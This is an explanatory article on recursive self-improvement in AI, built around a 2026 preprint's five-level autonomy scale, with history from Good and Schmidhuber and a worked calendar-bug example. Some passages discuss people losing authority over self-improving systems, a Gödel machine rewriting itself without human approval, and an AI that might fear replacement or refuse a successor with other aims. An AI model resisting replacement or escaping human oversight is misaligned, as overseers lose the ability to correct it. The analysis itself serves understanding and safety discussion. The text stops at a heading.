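# "The last AI built by humans": the roadmap to AI that builds its own successors

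## The Live Science report and the paper behind it

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system's improvements to itself make it better at producing the next improvements. The idea dates from the 1960s and remained a thought experiment for decades. It became a practical question once AI companies began using their own systems to build the next ones. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, AI agents inside these companies now write and run code, fix research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

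On 30 October 2026, Live Science published *Could AI ever build itself?*, Owen Hughes's report on a paper about how much of that remaining work machines could take over. Hughes wrote that researchers in China had tried to work out the steps toward "the last AI built by humans", a system that could build its own successors. According to Hughes, the researchers hope such systems could help with the rising cost of developing advanced models. They also propose a five-level scale for classifying AI systems by their ability to improve themselves.

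*The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement* is a preprint, meaning that its authors put it online before any journal had reviewed it. They posted it on 10 September 2026 and revised it on 15 September, so the earliest press coverage, from 14 September, is based on the first version. The work comes from Theseus Labs and was led by Zhou Xuanhe of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The paper's 35 authors also include researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), the Shanghai AI Lab and elsewhere. Much of the paper is a survey in which the authors sorted 491 existing research papers using their scale, as The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) reported. The rest is a roadmap of what would have to happen for AI to reach the top of that scale.

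### A coding agent that keeps failing on one kind of bug

The paper assumes readers know some machine learning vocabulary, most of which can be introduced with one invented example. Suppose a company uses an AI system to fix bugs in its calendar app. The system reads each user's bug report, edits the app's code and runs some tests. It fixes most bugs on the first attempt but keeps failing on those that involve time zones. For example, a user in Auckland books a meeting for 9 a.m. on Monday, and the app shows it on Sunday evening. The system's fix adds twelve hours to every time shown in New Zealand. This is correct in July, but in January, when New Zealand is on summer time, every meeting appears an hour early.

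The core of this system is a *model*, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, such as a bug report and a few files of code, and computes what text should follow. Its output depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers inside the function. In *pretraining*, developers start with random weights and run a procedure that gradually adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. *Post-training* adjusts the weights further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of worked examples of good answers, or tasks in which a solution earns a reward if it passes a check. The calendar company's model gets its general knowledge of time zones from pretraining and its tendency to follow a request through to a finished repair mostly from post-training.

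A model alone only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when other software, called the *harness*, lets it act. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), an explainer by the Chinese technology site Ifanr (爱范儿) prompted by the fuss over RSI, compares the harness to an operating system. The harness handles the agent's tools, stored memory and permissions, divides up tasks and checks results. It also manages the context, the text the model has before it at a given moment.

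The harness matters here because developers can change it without changing the model's weights. An engineer at the calendar company could add a standing note to the agent's memory ("New Zealand changes its clocks twice a year") or supply a tool that converts times correctly. 爱范儿 gives similar examples from research, where an AI that keeps losing track of experimental conditions can improve its record-keeping, and an AI whose tool keeps producing errors can repair the tool's interface. Such changes can make the whole system noticeably more capable, and that system may then help develop the next model.

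The engineer needs a *benchmark* to find out whether the note helped. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Here it might be 200 old time-zone bugs, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. The *evaluator* is whatever determines whether a change is an improvement. It is the test suite in this example, but it can also be a second model or a person. An evaluator can be wrong. If all 200 bugs came from users in New Zealand in July, an agent that always adds twelve hours would get a perfect score, and the company would keep a change that fails every user in January.

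The last term is *compute*, the processing power used to train or run a model, which developers usually measure in chips and hours. The possible fixes for the time-zone problem need very different amounts of it. Adding a note takes almost no compute beyond another run of the benchmark. Post-training the model on several thousand time-zone bugs would occupy a number of specialised chips for hours or days. Pretraining a new model, in the hope that it will handle time zones better, can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months, and no company would do that to fix one bug.

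### What the authors argue

Whichever remedy the company chooses, somebody has to find the weakness, gather relevant experience, make a change, test it, and then keep or reject it. This cycle is the *improvement loop*. "The last AI built by humans" argues that self-improving AI should be analyzed in terms of this loop, and that an AI's autonomy within it can be graded. A benchmark score shows how well a system performs on a given day, but not who was responsible for getting it there. In the calendar company, the engineers noticed that the failures had a common cause, wrote the note, picked the 200 test bugs and approved the result. The agent could take over these decisions one after another. The five levels record how far this has gone, from an AI that carries out improvements designed by people to one that changes the method by which it and its successors are improved. A *successor* is the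 next version of a system, which inherits the changes that passed the tests.

The paper's levels measure how much of the improvement process an AI controls, not how capable it is. A model that runs most of a small loop by itself can therefore rank above a much stronger one that decides nothing because engineers diagnose each weakness and choose each fix. The levels don't measure pace either. An agent that rewrites its own method of finding bugs and gains a tenth of a percent would be at the same level as one that doubles its success rate. The Rundown AI made this point by comparing the levels with the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which address how fast and how extensive automated research becomes, and the risks it brings.

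*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), another preprint from the same month, starts from a similar idea and argues that "the unit of progress is the loop, not the model". It claims that the next stage of progress depends less on the capability of models than on the number of loops and the places where developers can close them, and that the useful question is therefore how few resources it takes to close a loop in a field that has never had one. Both papers use the loop as their unit, but *MetaRSI / RSI2* counts loops across fields, while the 35 authors ask which decisions the AI makes within a loop.

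"The last AI built by humans" implies much more than a grading scheme. Taken literally, it means that people design one more system, that system designs the next, and engineers are no longer needed for the ones after it. 爱范儿 describes this as people making a system that can go on making models. The paper does not report building such a system, and its subtitle says "toward". According to The Rundown AI, gains that continue across successive generations of models remain an open problem. The title also suggests a more complete departure of people than the roadmap describes. Even at the fifth level, where people stop designing each new system, they may still set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto a release.

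The authors have a stake in the paper's subject. Theseus Labs works on self-improving AI, and the paper's cases include its own system and those of its partners. ByteDance also develops large models. Such an organisation benefits if other researchers and investors come to see RSI as the next milestone, and here it also helped draw up the scale on which its own work appears. This is more reason for caution about where the paper places particular systems than about its definitions, which anyone can test on a new case. The placements depend far more on the authors' judgement and on what developers chose to disclose.

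Outside researchers have begun to apply the definitions. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an October paper on reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents, cites the roadmap under the name of its first author, Duan. It places its improvement loop at the first three levels of the scale and expressly does not claim the fifth. It also calls a gain self-improvement only when the gain is measured against a control lineage, a parallel line of versions used for comparison. This is only one paper, but it shows that researchers can use the scale to limit their claims as well as to inflate them. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evaluation evidence behind claims of RSI, also cites the roadmap.

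### Reception

The term "recursive self-improvement" was already popular when the paper appeared. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it spread across social media after Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic added that the trend pointed toward AI systems that design and refine themselves. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, the older name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

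Some Chinese commentators were tired of the term within days. On 15 September, 爱范儿 introduced RSI as the latest buzzword from an industry it considered unequalled at coining them. It laid out the paper's five levels without objecting to them and reserved its scorn for the American companies. In its view, the leading laboratories warn that AI may escape control, then cite that danger as a reason to build stronger systems with more chips and capital. It added that safety audits would burden small competitors more than large ones. It also questioned the motives of Nvidia, whose chief executive plays down the danger, because any slowdown would leave the company with unsold chips. These arguments about motives give readers grounds to distrust the publicity around RSI, but they don't address whether an AI can improve its own method of improvement.

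Two reviews from the end of September did take up that question. *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a long introduction by Zhao Zhimin, a member of the learning community Datawhale, appeared on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). It says that loops running within fixed boundaries now exist and produce real gains, but that there is no public evidence that an improved system is better at making the next improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey posted a day later, goes slightly further. It finds that systems can retain useful changes and "in limited settings" improve how they produce later ones, though the studies do not establish self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates. Both findings fall well short of what the roadmap's title suggests.

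The general press was more excited, at least in its headlines. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'The Last AI Built by Humans'* (2026) continued, "Chinese Tech Firms Race To Build AI That No Longer Needs Human Engineers". The subheading was milder and referred to a preprint that describes a progression, and the article's summary mentioned limits on compute and unresolved safety problems. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) called the levels a plan, though its summary said researchers were "exploring" how systems could eventually refine themselves. The image of a race is older than the paper. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, used it in the *South China Morning Post* on 12 June, three months earlier, in a story about Chinese developers trying to close the gap with Anthropic.

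The paper supports only a small part of this. It shows that a sizeable group of researchers in China, some of them at a very large company, regard RSI as a goal worth mapping in detail. It contains a scale of autonomy and a sorted collection of published research, which cannot show which country is ahead or how much money and compute anyone has committed. It is also not a statement of national policy. The Rundown AI cautioned that the paper reflects its authors' outlook and that China's wider tolerance for the risks of RSI remains unclear. It did see a contrast between the authors, who present RSI as a milestone, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which treat the extensive automation of AI research as an area of risk.

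That contrast does not split neatly by country either. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, considers RSI a critical pathway to AGI. His view is better evidence of Chinese commercial ambition than anything in the roadmap. He also warned that systems able to improve their own development would create new risks for human oversight.

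## What recursive self-improvement means

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea before it had its current name. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. Machines would then take over every problem in science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Good thought this might lead to a utopia or to human extinction, depending on how the machines handled the situation. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

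Good's best-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

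Writers often quote this sentence without the proviso, as James Barrat noted in a book extract on Gizmodo, and the omission changes its meaning. Good claimed only that people would *need* no further inventions if the machine helped them control it. If it did not, they would need to invent at least one more thing, a means of control, while competing with a machine that is better at inventing. The proviso also has a weakness, because people would have to trust the machine's advice on control before they knew how to control it. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted the proviso and still thought that Good had avoided the most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The roadmap's title echoes Good's sentence but omits the word "need" and the proviso.

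Good's machine designs other machines and does not have to alter its own code. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

### A machine that must prove each change is useful

Good's passage does not explain how a machine would tell a better design from a worse one. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a strict test. He described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

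People start the machine with an ordinary problem-solving program, which need not be a good one, and a utility function, a formula that defines success. A typical choice is the expected total of all rewards from now, *t*, until the end of the machine's life, *T*, or *u* = E[*r*(*t*) + … + *r*(*T*)]. A robot might lose reward each time it bumps into an obstacle. The machine also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its utility function and whatever people know about its environment.

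Part of the initial program, the proof searcher, then generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove that carrying one out now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace everything, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program as it is includes the option of searching further, so a rewrite has to beat whatever the machine could expect to gain by waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber could therefore show that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms, its resources and the way it began its search.

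If the calendar company's agent were a Gödel machine, it could keep the note about New Zealand's clocks only after proving from its axioms that the note increases expected reward over its remaining lifetime. The higher benchmark score that the note produced would not be enough. The proof would require axioms about the bugs users will report, and nobody can write those down with much confidence.

Schmidhuber acknowledged a deeper limit. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any sound formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so even with unlimited compute, the machine would have to pass up improvements whose value it could not prove. A real machine would also miss those it could not prove in time. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and later self-modifying systems generally test their changes instead of proving them useful.

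The Gödel machine also doesn't guarantee that a system keeps getting better at improving itself. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber pointed out that an optimal rewrite could destroy the proof searcher. This makes sense near the end of the machine's lifetime, when more searching would lose more utility than any further rewrite could gain. The machine maximises the utility people gave it, and getting better at self-improvement is only one way to do that.

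### The capacity to improve

According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, developed the concept of recursive self-improvement in 2001 and 2007 as part of his work on "seed AI", an AI designed to improve itself. He meant self-improvement that increases the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

A program can improve itself without getting better at making improvements. An optimising compiler, for example, translates source code into instructions that run fast on a chip. If a programmer runs the compiler on its own source code, the new copy will do its job in less time. But it will produce exactly the same instructions as the old copy, so running it on itself again achieves nothing.

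Human science is a less clear example. Discoveries help people make more discoveries, but Yudkowsky thought this did not fully qualify, because the brain that makes them has barely changed in ten thousand years. An AI that could redesign its own way of thinking would have no such fixed part. In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), he argued that such a process would either stall or accelerate rapidly. Someone can accept the definition of RSI without accepting this prediction.

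### Four processes that are easy to confuse

Much of the talk about AI improving itself concerns processes that do not meet Yudkowsky's condition. It helps to separate four of them.

| Process | What defines it | At the calendar company |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting one answer | The system revises its work during a task and keeps nothing afterwards. | The agent's repair fails a test, so it tries another. |
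| AI helping people build AI | An AI does part of the work of developing an AI system, under people's direction. | Engineers ask the agent to write the script that runs their benchmark. |
| Lasting self-improvement | The system makes a change to itself, and later tasks or versions start from that change. | The agent notices its time-zone failures and writes the New Zealand note into its own memory. |
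| Recursive self-improvement | The system makes a lasting change that also leaves it better at producing further improvements. | The agent revises how it looks for its own weaknesses, then fixes one that the old method would have missed. |

Unlike a corrected answer, a lasting improvement changes the system in a way that remains after the task ends. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from experience, offers a usable test. The system must keep the change based on evidence from that experience, and later generations must start from it unless another update replaces it.

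The line between lasting and recursive self-improvement is harder to find. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reduces it to two questions: does the system perform its task better, and does its new procedure train a learner better? Suppose a procedure P turns a learner L into L′ on a fixed budget, and J is the score on the task. The system performs better if J(L′) > J(L). The new procedure trains better if, starting from the same L with the same budget, it produces a learner that scores higher than L′.

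For a coding agent, these questions are hard to separate because fixing bugs and improving the agent both involve writing code. Knowing which part changed isn't enough to separate them either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) explains that a change to weights, memory or code can affect how a system acts, how it goes on learning, or both. The note about New Zealand only helps the agent fix bugs, but another note in the same memory file, on recognising when several failures have one cause, could help it find its next weakness.

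A change that reaches the improver can also make it worse. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) calls recursion *structural* when a change inherited from one round of improvement controls a later round. It calls recursion *effective* when the change produces better successors on comparable budgets and under independent assessment. An agent that adopts a new way of finding weaknesses but then finds fewer of them has only structural recursion. Yudkowsky's condition requires effective recursion.

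AI helping people build AI describes who does the work, so it can overlap with lasting or recursive improvement. Current definitions of RSI conflict here. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, a point the company says it has not reached. A laboratory could therefore have RSI in Ord's sense and be far from it in Anthropic's. Anthropic's definition also leaves out Yudkowsky's condition, since an AI might autonomously design a successor that is no better at designing AI.

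*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deals with the conflict sensibly by adding a second term, *autonomous* RSI, for the stronger case in which AI systems do much of the work in each round with limited human direction. Anyone claiming autonomous RSI has to specify how much of the work people still do, and at which stages.

### Hard cases

A model that retries until a test passes is correcting one answer. If its attempts are independent, the twenty-first is no more likely to succeed than the first. Retrying can still look like progress, because a model that solves a problem on 10 percent of attempts has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. If the developers save the successful attempts and train the model on them, the process can become lasting self-improvement.

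Suppose a model writes faster chip code for its own training process. If this code accounts for half of the training time and now runs twice as fast, training takes three quarters as long as before. The model that wrote the code doesn't improve, because its weights are already fixed, but the company could train its successor on a third more text in the original time. If the company used the saving to cut its bills instead, no model would improve.

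If engineers commissioned and approved the chip code, this is AI helping people build AI. The improvement is lasting if the successor benefits, and recursive if the successor is also better at speeding up training or some other part of AI development. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts better code for the next generation as the narrowest form of RSI, provided that the better systems go on to help research even more. One faster piece of chip code does not show that they will. Even if later models made that code run instantly, they would save only the half of the original training time that it took up.

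**A model can be trained on its own data by a fixed recipe.** The model attempts thousands of problems, an automatic test discards the wrong solutions, and developers train the model on the rest. They then repeat the procedure with the new model. The improvement lasts, but sources disagree about whether it is recursive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats a system as a precursor to recursive self-improvement if its rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay largely fixed. *From AGI to ASI* includes data-driven improvement among the mechanisms that can produce recursive self-improvement.

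Both positions have merit. The recipe stays the same, but the model is part of the improver because it writes the training data. The capacity to improve has grown if the later model's data would train a fresh copy of the original model better than the earlier data did, but not if the later model is only better at solving the problems. The fixed test also limits what the model can learn, because a solution that the test wrongly rejects never enters the training data.

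**One model (A) designs a better recipe for a different model (B).** B performs better because of A's work, while A itself may be unchanged. If B goes to work answering customers' questions and A keeps designing recipes, A has improved another system. If B takes over as the designer and does the job better than A, the process is recursive, even though neither model changed its own weights. Whether it counts as *self*-improvement depends on what the "self" is.

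### What the "self" is

A successor can have entirely new weights, and sometimes a new architecture, as long as it inherits the changes that the earlier system kept. The calendar company could replace its model with one from another supplier, and the next round would still build on the last if the company kept the agent's notes, tools and method for finding weaknesses. If it erased these, the next round would start from nothing, even with the same model.

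Others have looked for continuity in the system's goal. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) treats self-improvement as an economic decision in which an AI builds a better AI to replace it. On this view, the AI would want to do so as long as the replacement served its goal more efficiently, but might refuse to build a successor it expected to have other aims. Al Williams (2026), discussing Good's paper in *Musing On AI From 1964*, raised a simpler obstacle: the machine might be afraid of being replaced. These motives could affect whether an AI takes part in RSI, but they don't have to be part of the definition, because a system without stable goals could still contribute to a process that makes each successor better at designing the next.

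In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a November 2026 essay for Tech Policy Press, Eryk Salvaggio asked what the "self" in the term is. He argued that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, and that "self-improvement" in practice means replacing human judgement in a particular task with an automatic substitute. He took this point from a July survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*. Improvement requires something to generate the signal that guides it and something that can change that signal. Salvaggio doubts that today's models can do this equally well in every part of their own design.

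He compared a fully closed system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. He argued that many agents with the same training will tend to converge, so recursive improvement needs more varied input than they can supply to one another. As evidence he cited a study from the summer of 2026 that gave models research questions from human-written papers not yet published. The models designed, ran and assessed their own experiments, and the papers' authors graded the results. The models handled the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed.

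The usual reply is that the improvement loop has to recur, but no single program does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes RSI as something that AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can carry out together. *From AGI to ASI* uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the improvement process acts on itself. By this standard, a laboratory of people and agents counts. Vinge suggested something similar in 1993, when he proposed treating a group of people on a computer network as a "combination organism".

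This reply answers the question about identity, but it makes the term very broad. Chip companies have long used computers to design better computers, which then helped them design the next ones. If any organisation that benefits from its own products counts, RSI began long before modern AI. A claim of RSI is informative only if it specifies which part of the work AI has taken over and whether the resulting AI does that part better.

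The reply does not remove Salvaggio's concern about signals either. A loop of many programs can go wrong in the same way as one program if they all depend on the same poor evaluator. The calendar agent with 200 test bugs from July could run for years without learning about January. But the definition of RSI does not require a sealed system, so a loop can take in fresh bug reports, experimental results or people's judgements. The summer study shows that the models it tested were poor at recognising failure, but this may not be true of later ones. Salvaggio's objection is therefore stronger against the idea in the roadmap's title that people drop out of the process than against recursive improvement in general.

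### Three readings of "the last AI built by humans"

How much work people would still do depends on what "built by humans" means. Read literally as a claim about *labour*, the title means that people do none of the work on later systems, including making chips, building data centres and keeping the power on. Most definitions of RSI demand far less. Even the autonomous RSI of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* can depend on human infrastructure and resources. A narrower reading covers only research and programming. Large companies are moving towards automating both, but an AI that writes most of the code has not removed human labour if people still have to check it. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's developers had to check AI-written code line by line.

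The title could instead mean that people make no *design decisions*. They would no longer choose which weakness to work on, what data to use or which architecture to try. In the same article, an expert named Yang described a system that could be told only to develop a superintelligence and would work out all the smaller tasks itself. Yang said that people still decided which part of the code the AI should improve. Either labour or design could be automated without the other. Technicians might install servers to a plan that an AI drew up, or a research director might choose every feature of a model and leave all the coding to agents.

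On the most drastic reading, people have no *authority* over later systems and could not set the objective, withhold compute, reject a successor or stop the process. Neither of the other changes automatically leads to this. A company could let AI write all the code and make every design choice and still refuse to release the result, though it would need some way to judge a system that none of its staff had designed.

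The roadmap fits the reading about design decisions best, since even its fifth level leaves room for people to set objectives and veto releases. Good's proviso concerns authority, because his machine takes over the inventing and people are safe only if they can still control it. The Gödel machine shows that people who start with authority over a machine may not keep it. People choose its utility function, but the machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that the rewrite serves that function, and Schmidhuber's basic design doesn't require human approval first.

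## The five levels of the roadmap

The roadmap ranks an AI system by which decisions in the improvement loop it makes itself. At Level 1, the AI carries out updates that people designed. At Level 2, it also chooses how to update, which The Rundown AI says includes diagnosing its own weak spots. At Level 3, it also decides what experience to gather, meaning the data, tasks or practice it will learn from. At Level 4, it also adapts to the environment in which it is deployed. 爱范儿 adds that the AI has to turn feedback from that environment into lasting changes. At Level 5, it also changes the method of improvement, and its successors keep using the new method.

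| Level | What people supply | What the AI decides | What later versions inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The diagnosis, the planned update, the data and the tests | Only how to carry out the plan | The update that people designed |
| 2 | The data or records to work from, and the tests | What is wrong and how to fix it | The fix that the AI chose |
| 3 | A goal, tests and somewhere to gather experience | Also what experience to gather | The fix and the experience behind it |
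| 4 | A goal, tests and permission to change while in use | Also how to adapt to the conditions it meets in use | Changes that respond to those conditions |
| 5 | Objectives, limits and any protected tests | Also how to find, make and test later improvements | The revised method |

An AI can do all the coding and testing for an update and still be at Level 1 if an engineer found the weakness and specified the fix. Live Science describes development at the lower levels as largely human-led. Humans do largely direct the work at these levels, but they don't necessarily do most of it themselves.

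### One agent at all five levels

The calendar company's bug-fixing agent could pass through all five levels without any change to its model's weights. At first, it converts UTC to New Zealand time by always adding twelve hours, which is wrong in January, when daylight saving time makes the difference thirteen.

At Level 1, the engineers read the failed repairs and see that the agent treats each country's offset from Greenwich time as a constant. They decide it needs a tool that looks up the offset for a given place and date, and write a specification. The agent writes the tool, runs the 200 test bugs and reports the score, and an engineer installs the tool in the harness, where later versions will find it. The agent makes some choices about how to lay out the code, but the engineers choose what to improve. If the agent is equally bad at rounding prices, that won't be fixed until an engineer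 notices.

At Level 2, the engineers give the agent a log of the month's 300 failed repairs and tell it to do better. The agent finds that 40 of them involve dates after a clock change. It considers adding a note to its memory, building a look-up tool, and doing some post-training. It tries the first two and keeps the tool because it repairs more of the test bugs. But the engineers chose the log and the tests, which limits what the agent can learn. For example, clocks on Australia's Lord Howe Island move by only half an hour in summer. If none of the logged failures came from there, a tool that assumes a full hour would appear to work perfectly.

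A Level 3 agent could find this gap because it can search for cases that nobody gave it. It finds that most of its failures come from four countries, so it generates bookings in every time zone on both sides of each clock change and collects time-zone bugs from public calendar projects. The first batch includes the half-hour change. The agent repairs the tool and keeps the new bookings as tests, and later versions start with both. All of this can happen on the company's own machines before any customer uses the result.

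Suppose a government then abolishes summer time at a month's notice. The tool's table of clock changes is now wrong for that country, but every test still passes because the tests are based on the old rule. Customers there begin moving their meetings back by hand. At its next monthly review, a Level 4 agent recognises that these corrections share a cause, finds the government's announcement, updates the table and adds a test for the new rule. If it only corrected the meetings that customers had complained about, the next version would make the same mistake, and the agent would not have reached Level 4.

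Since Level 2, the agent has looked for weaknesses using a routine that the engineers wrote. Once a month it sorts the failures, picks the most common problem, tries a few fixes and keeps the one with the best score. At Level 5 it can revise this routine. It reviews its past improvements and finds that it acted on the time-zone problem only after 40 failures, although the first three, each wrong by exactly one hour, were enough to reveal it. It replaces the monthly review with a check after every failure, in which it guesses the cause and writes new tests to see if the same cause produces errors elsewhere. It then finds the problem with rounding prices after three failures instead of 40. The next version inherits the new routine and the time-zone tool, even if the company has switched to a different model.

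### Why Level 5 differs in kind

Up to Level 4, an agent gets better at its task using a method of improvement that somebody else gave it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* represents this fixed method as an improver *I*, which takes a history of failures *F* and returns a procedure *I*(*F*) that turns a learner into a better one. In the calendar example, *F* is the log of failed repairs, *I* is the monthly routine, and *I*(*F*) is the plan to build and install a time-zone tool.

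Below Level 5, an agent that chooses its own fixes will already use different procedures for different failures, but the routine that produces those procedures stays the same. At Level 5 the agent replaces *I* with a new improver *I*′, and the change is an improvement if *I*′(*F*) trains a learner better than *I*(*F*) does. The comparison has to use failures that neither improver has learned from, because otherwise *I*′ might do well only because it has memorized the answers.

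Levels 3 and 5 are easy to confuse, since both can affect what an agent learns from. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* distinguishes expanding a system's experience from including the way it acquires experience in what it recursively improves. An agent that collects bookings from every time zone is expanding its experience. If it changes how it decides which cases are worth collecting, it is changing the way it acquires experience, and this will affect its work on price rounding as much as on time zones. The paper also lists other parts of the method that a system might revise: the feedback it trains on, the routine that updates it, and the gate that determines which candidate changes it keeps.

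A change to the method usually takes work now and brings a benefit only later, if at all. Suppose the monthly routine uses ten hours of compute for each weakness it repairs, and the agent spends 40 hours developing a routine that needs only eight. The new routine saves two hours per weakness, so the company recovers the 40 hours only at the twentieth repair. A new time-zone tool, by contrast, helps with the next bug report from Auckland.

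A new method is also harder to evaluate. *Who Improves the Robot?*, which has its own scale from L0 to L5 for robots, separates the part of a robot that performs tasks from the procedure that improves the robot. It scores the task-performing part directly, but it can score the procedure only through the robots the procedure produces. The calendar company could likewise test the time-zone tool on its 200 bugs in an afternoon. To test the new routine, it would have to let the routine find and repair several weaknesses, then compare the resulting agent with one the old routine produced.

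However, this difference in kind does not give the scale a sharp boundary. A note in the agent's memory on how to recognise when several failures have one cause could count as Level 5, while the note about New Zealand's clocks could not. Yet both are single lines of text that the agent might write on the same day for the same reason.

Part of the method also stays fixed at Level 5. The calendar agent can rewrite its routine only because an instruction in its harness prompts it to review past improvements, and it may never change that instruction. 爱范儿 describes a more radical end point, at which an AI also proposes its own goals, changes the evaluation methods and rewrites the underlying logic of improvement. Level 5 covers a wide range below that, including an agent that revises only how it sorts its failures.

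### Systems that fit the scale badly

A system can edit its method without getting better at improving. AIDE², a 2026 system in which an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent, may be an example. Its developers gave the outer agent's job to an agent the system had discovered and to one people had engineered, with the same starting point and three runs each. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports that they finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and that the developers called the result inconclusive. The outcome can also depend on the model. STOP, an earlier program that improves the code it uses for improving code, produced an improver that helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

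The roadmap defines Level 5 by what the AI changes, so a change that achieves nothing can still qualify if it passes the tests. If the tests reject the new method, no successor inherits it, and the system has only attempted a Level 5 change. Poor tests will let many useless methods through. For example, if the calendar agent adopted a routine that finds fewer weaknesses, it would be at Level 5 with recursion that is structural but not effective. Anyone who reports that a system has reached Level 5 should therefore also report whether the new method beat the old one.

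**A system can be at Level 5 for its prompts and Level 1 for its weights.** For example, the calendar agent might freely rewrite its instructions for how to look for weaknesses, but only run post-training recipes that engineers write. Averaging the two levels to 3 would be meaningless, because Level 3 stands for a decision about gathering experience, not an amount halfway between them.

Some systems update these parts separately. *RSI-Env* (2026) presents an environment in which agents modify their own harness and train their own models. In one case, an agent scored 82.0 percent on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and reached 85.0 percent after revising its harness. The revised system then wrote 48 training examples and trained a new model on them, which raised the score to 88.0 percent.

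Here the change to the harness came first, and the system with the new harness did the research for the new weights. For the hypothetical calendar agent, "Level 1 for weights" is accurate only if the engineers keep its rewritten instructions from determining which training examples to write. Otherwise, its freedom over prompts would extend to its weights, and the label would be misleading. The scores from *RSI-Env* show that the research continued and another gain followed, but not whether the new harness made the agent a better researcher. Each step added three points. To separate the effect of the harness, someone would have to let the original system write its own 48 examples and see how well they worked.

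A short profile that gives a level for each part that can change describes such systems better than one number, and prevents confusion between scales that use similar labels for different things. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview from 23 November, puts agents that revise their harness, such as AIDE², at L2 and says they leave the base model unchanged. It finds only experimental evidence for L3, from models that change their own weights. In its main example, a model with 27 billion weights gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems and kept improving for eight rounds.

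The roadmap's definitions do not give weights that priority. A model that updates its weights by a recipe people designed can be at Level 1, while an agent that never changes its weights can be at Level 5 if it rewrites how it does research. AIDE² is therefore arguably at the top of one scale and near the bottom of another. An "L2" or "L5" in a headline means very little unless the headline also names the scale.

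A third awkward case is **a system that skips Level 4.** The robot skills in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* show how this could happen. A language model writes a program for a task such as moving an object on a cluttered table, tests it in simulation, studies any failures and repairs the program. When the program is good enough, the developers freeze it, and every later run starts by checking that the files haven't been altered. The frozen skills tested for reuse succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts on new layouts, with no model in control.

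Even the researchers' claim to Levels 1 to 3 is debatable, because people fixed the main practice layouts in advance, though the model could also run tests of its own. The model's weights, prompts, tools and way of diagnosing failures stay the same, so the system doesn't reach Level 5. But a later version could revise its way of diagnosing failures between one skill and the next. It would then make the decisions of Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, while the skills in use remained frozen.

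If each level requires all the levels below it, this later version would stay at Level 3 even though it changes its own method. It makes more sense to call it Level 5 and add that it does not adapt in use. Developers can have good reasons to keep it from adapting, since a frozen program is easier to check and every customer has the same one. Level 4 mostly concerns where an AI gets its feedback and whether it may change there, neither of which determines whether it can revise its method.

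### Two objections

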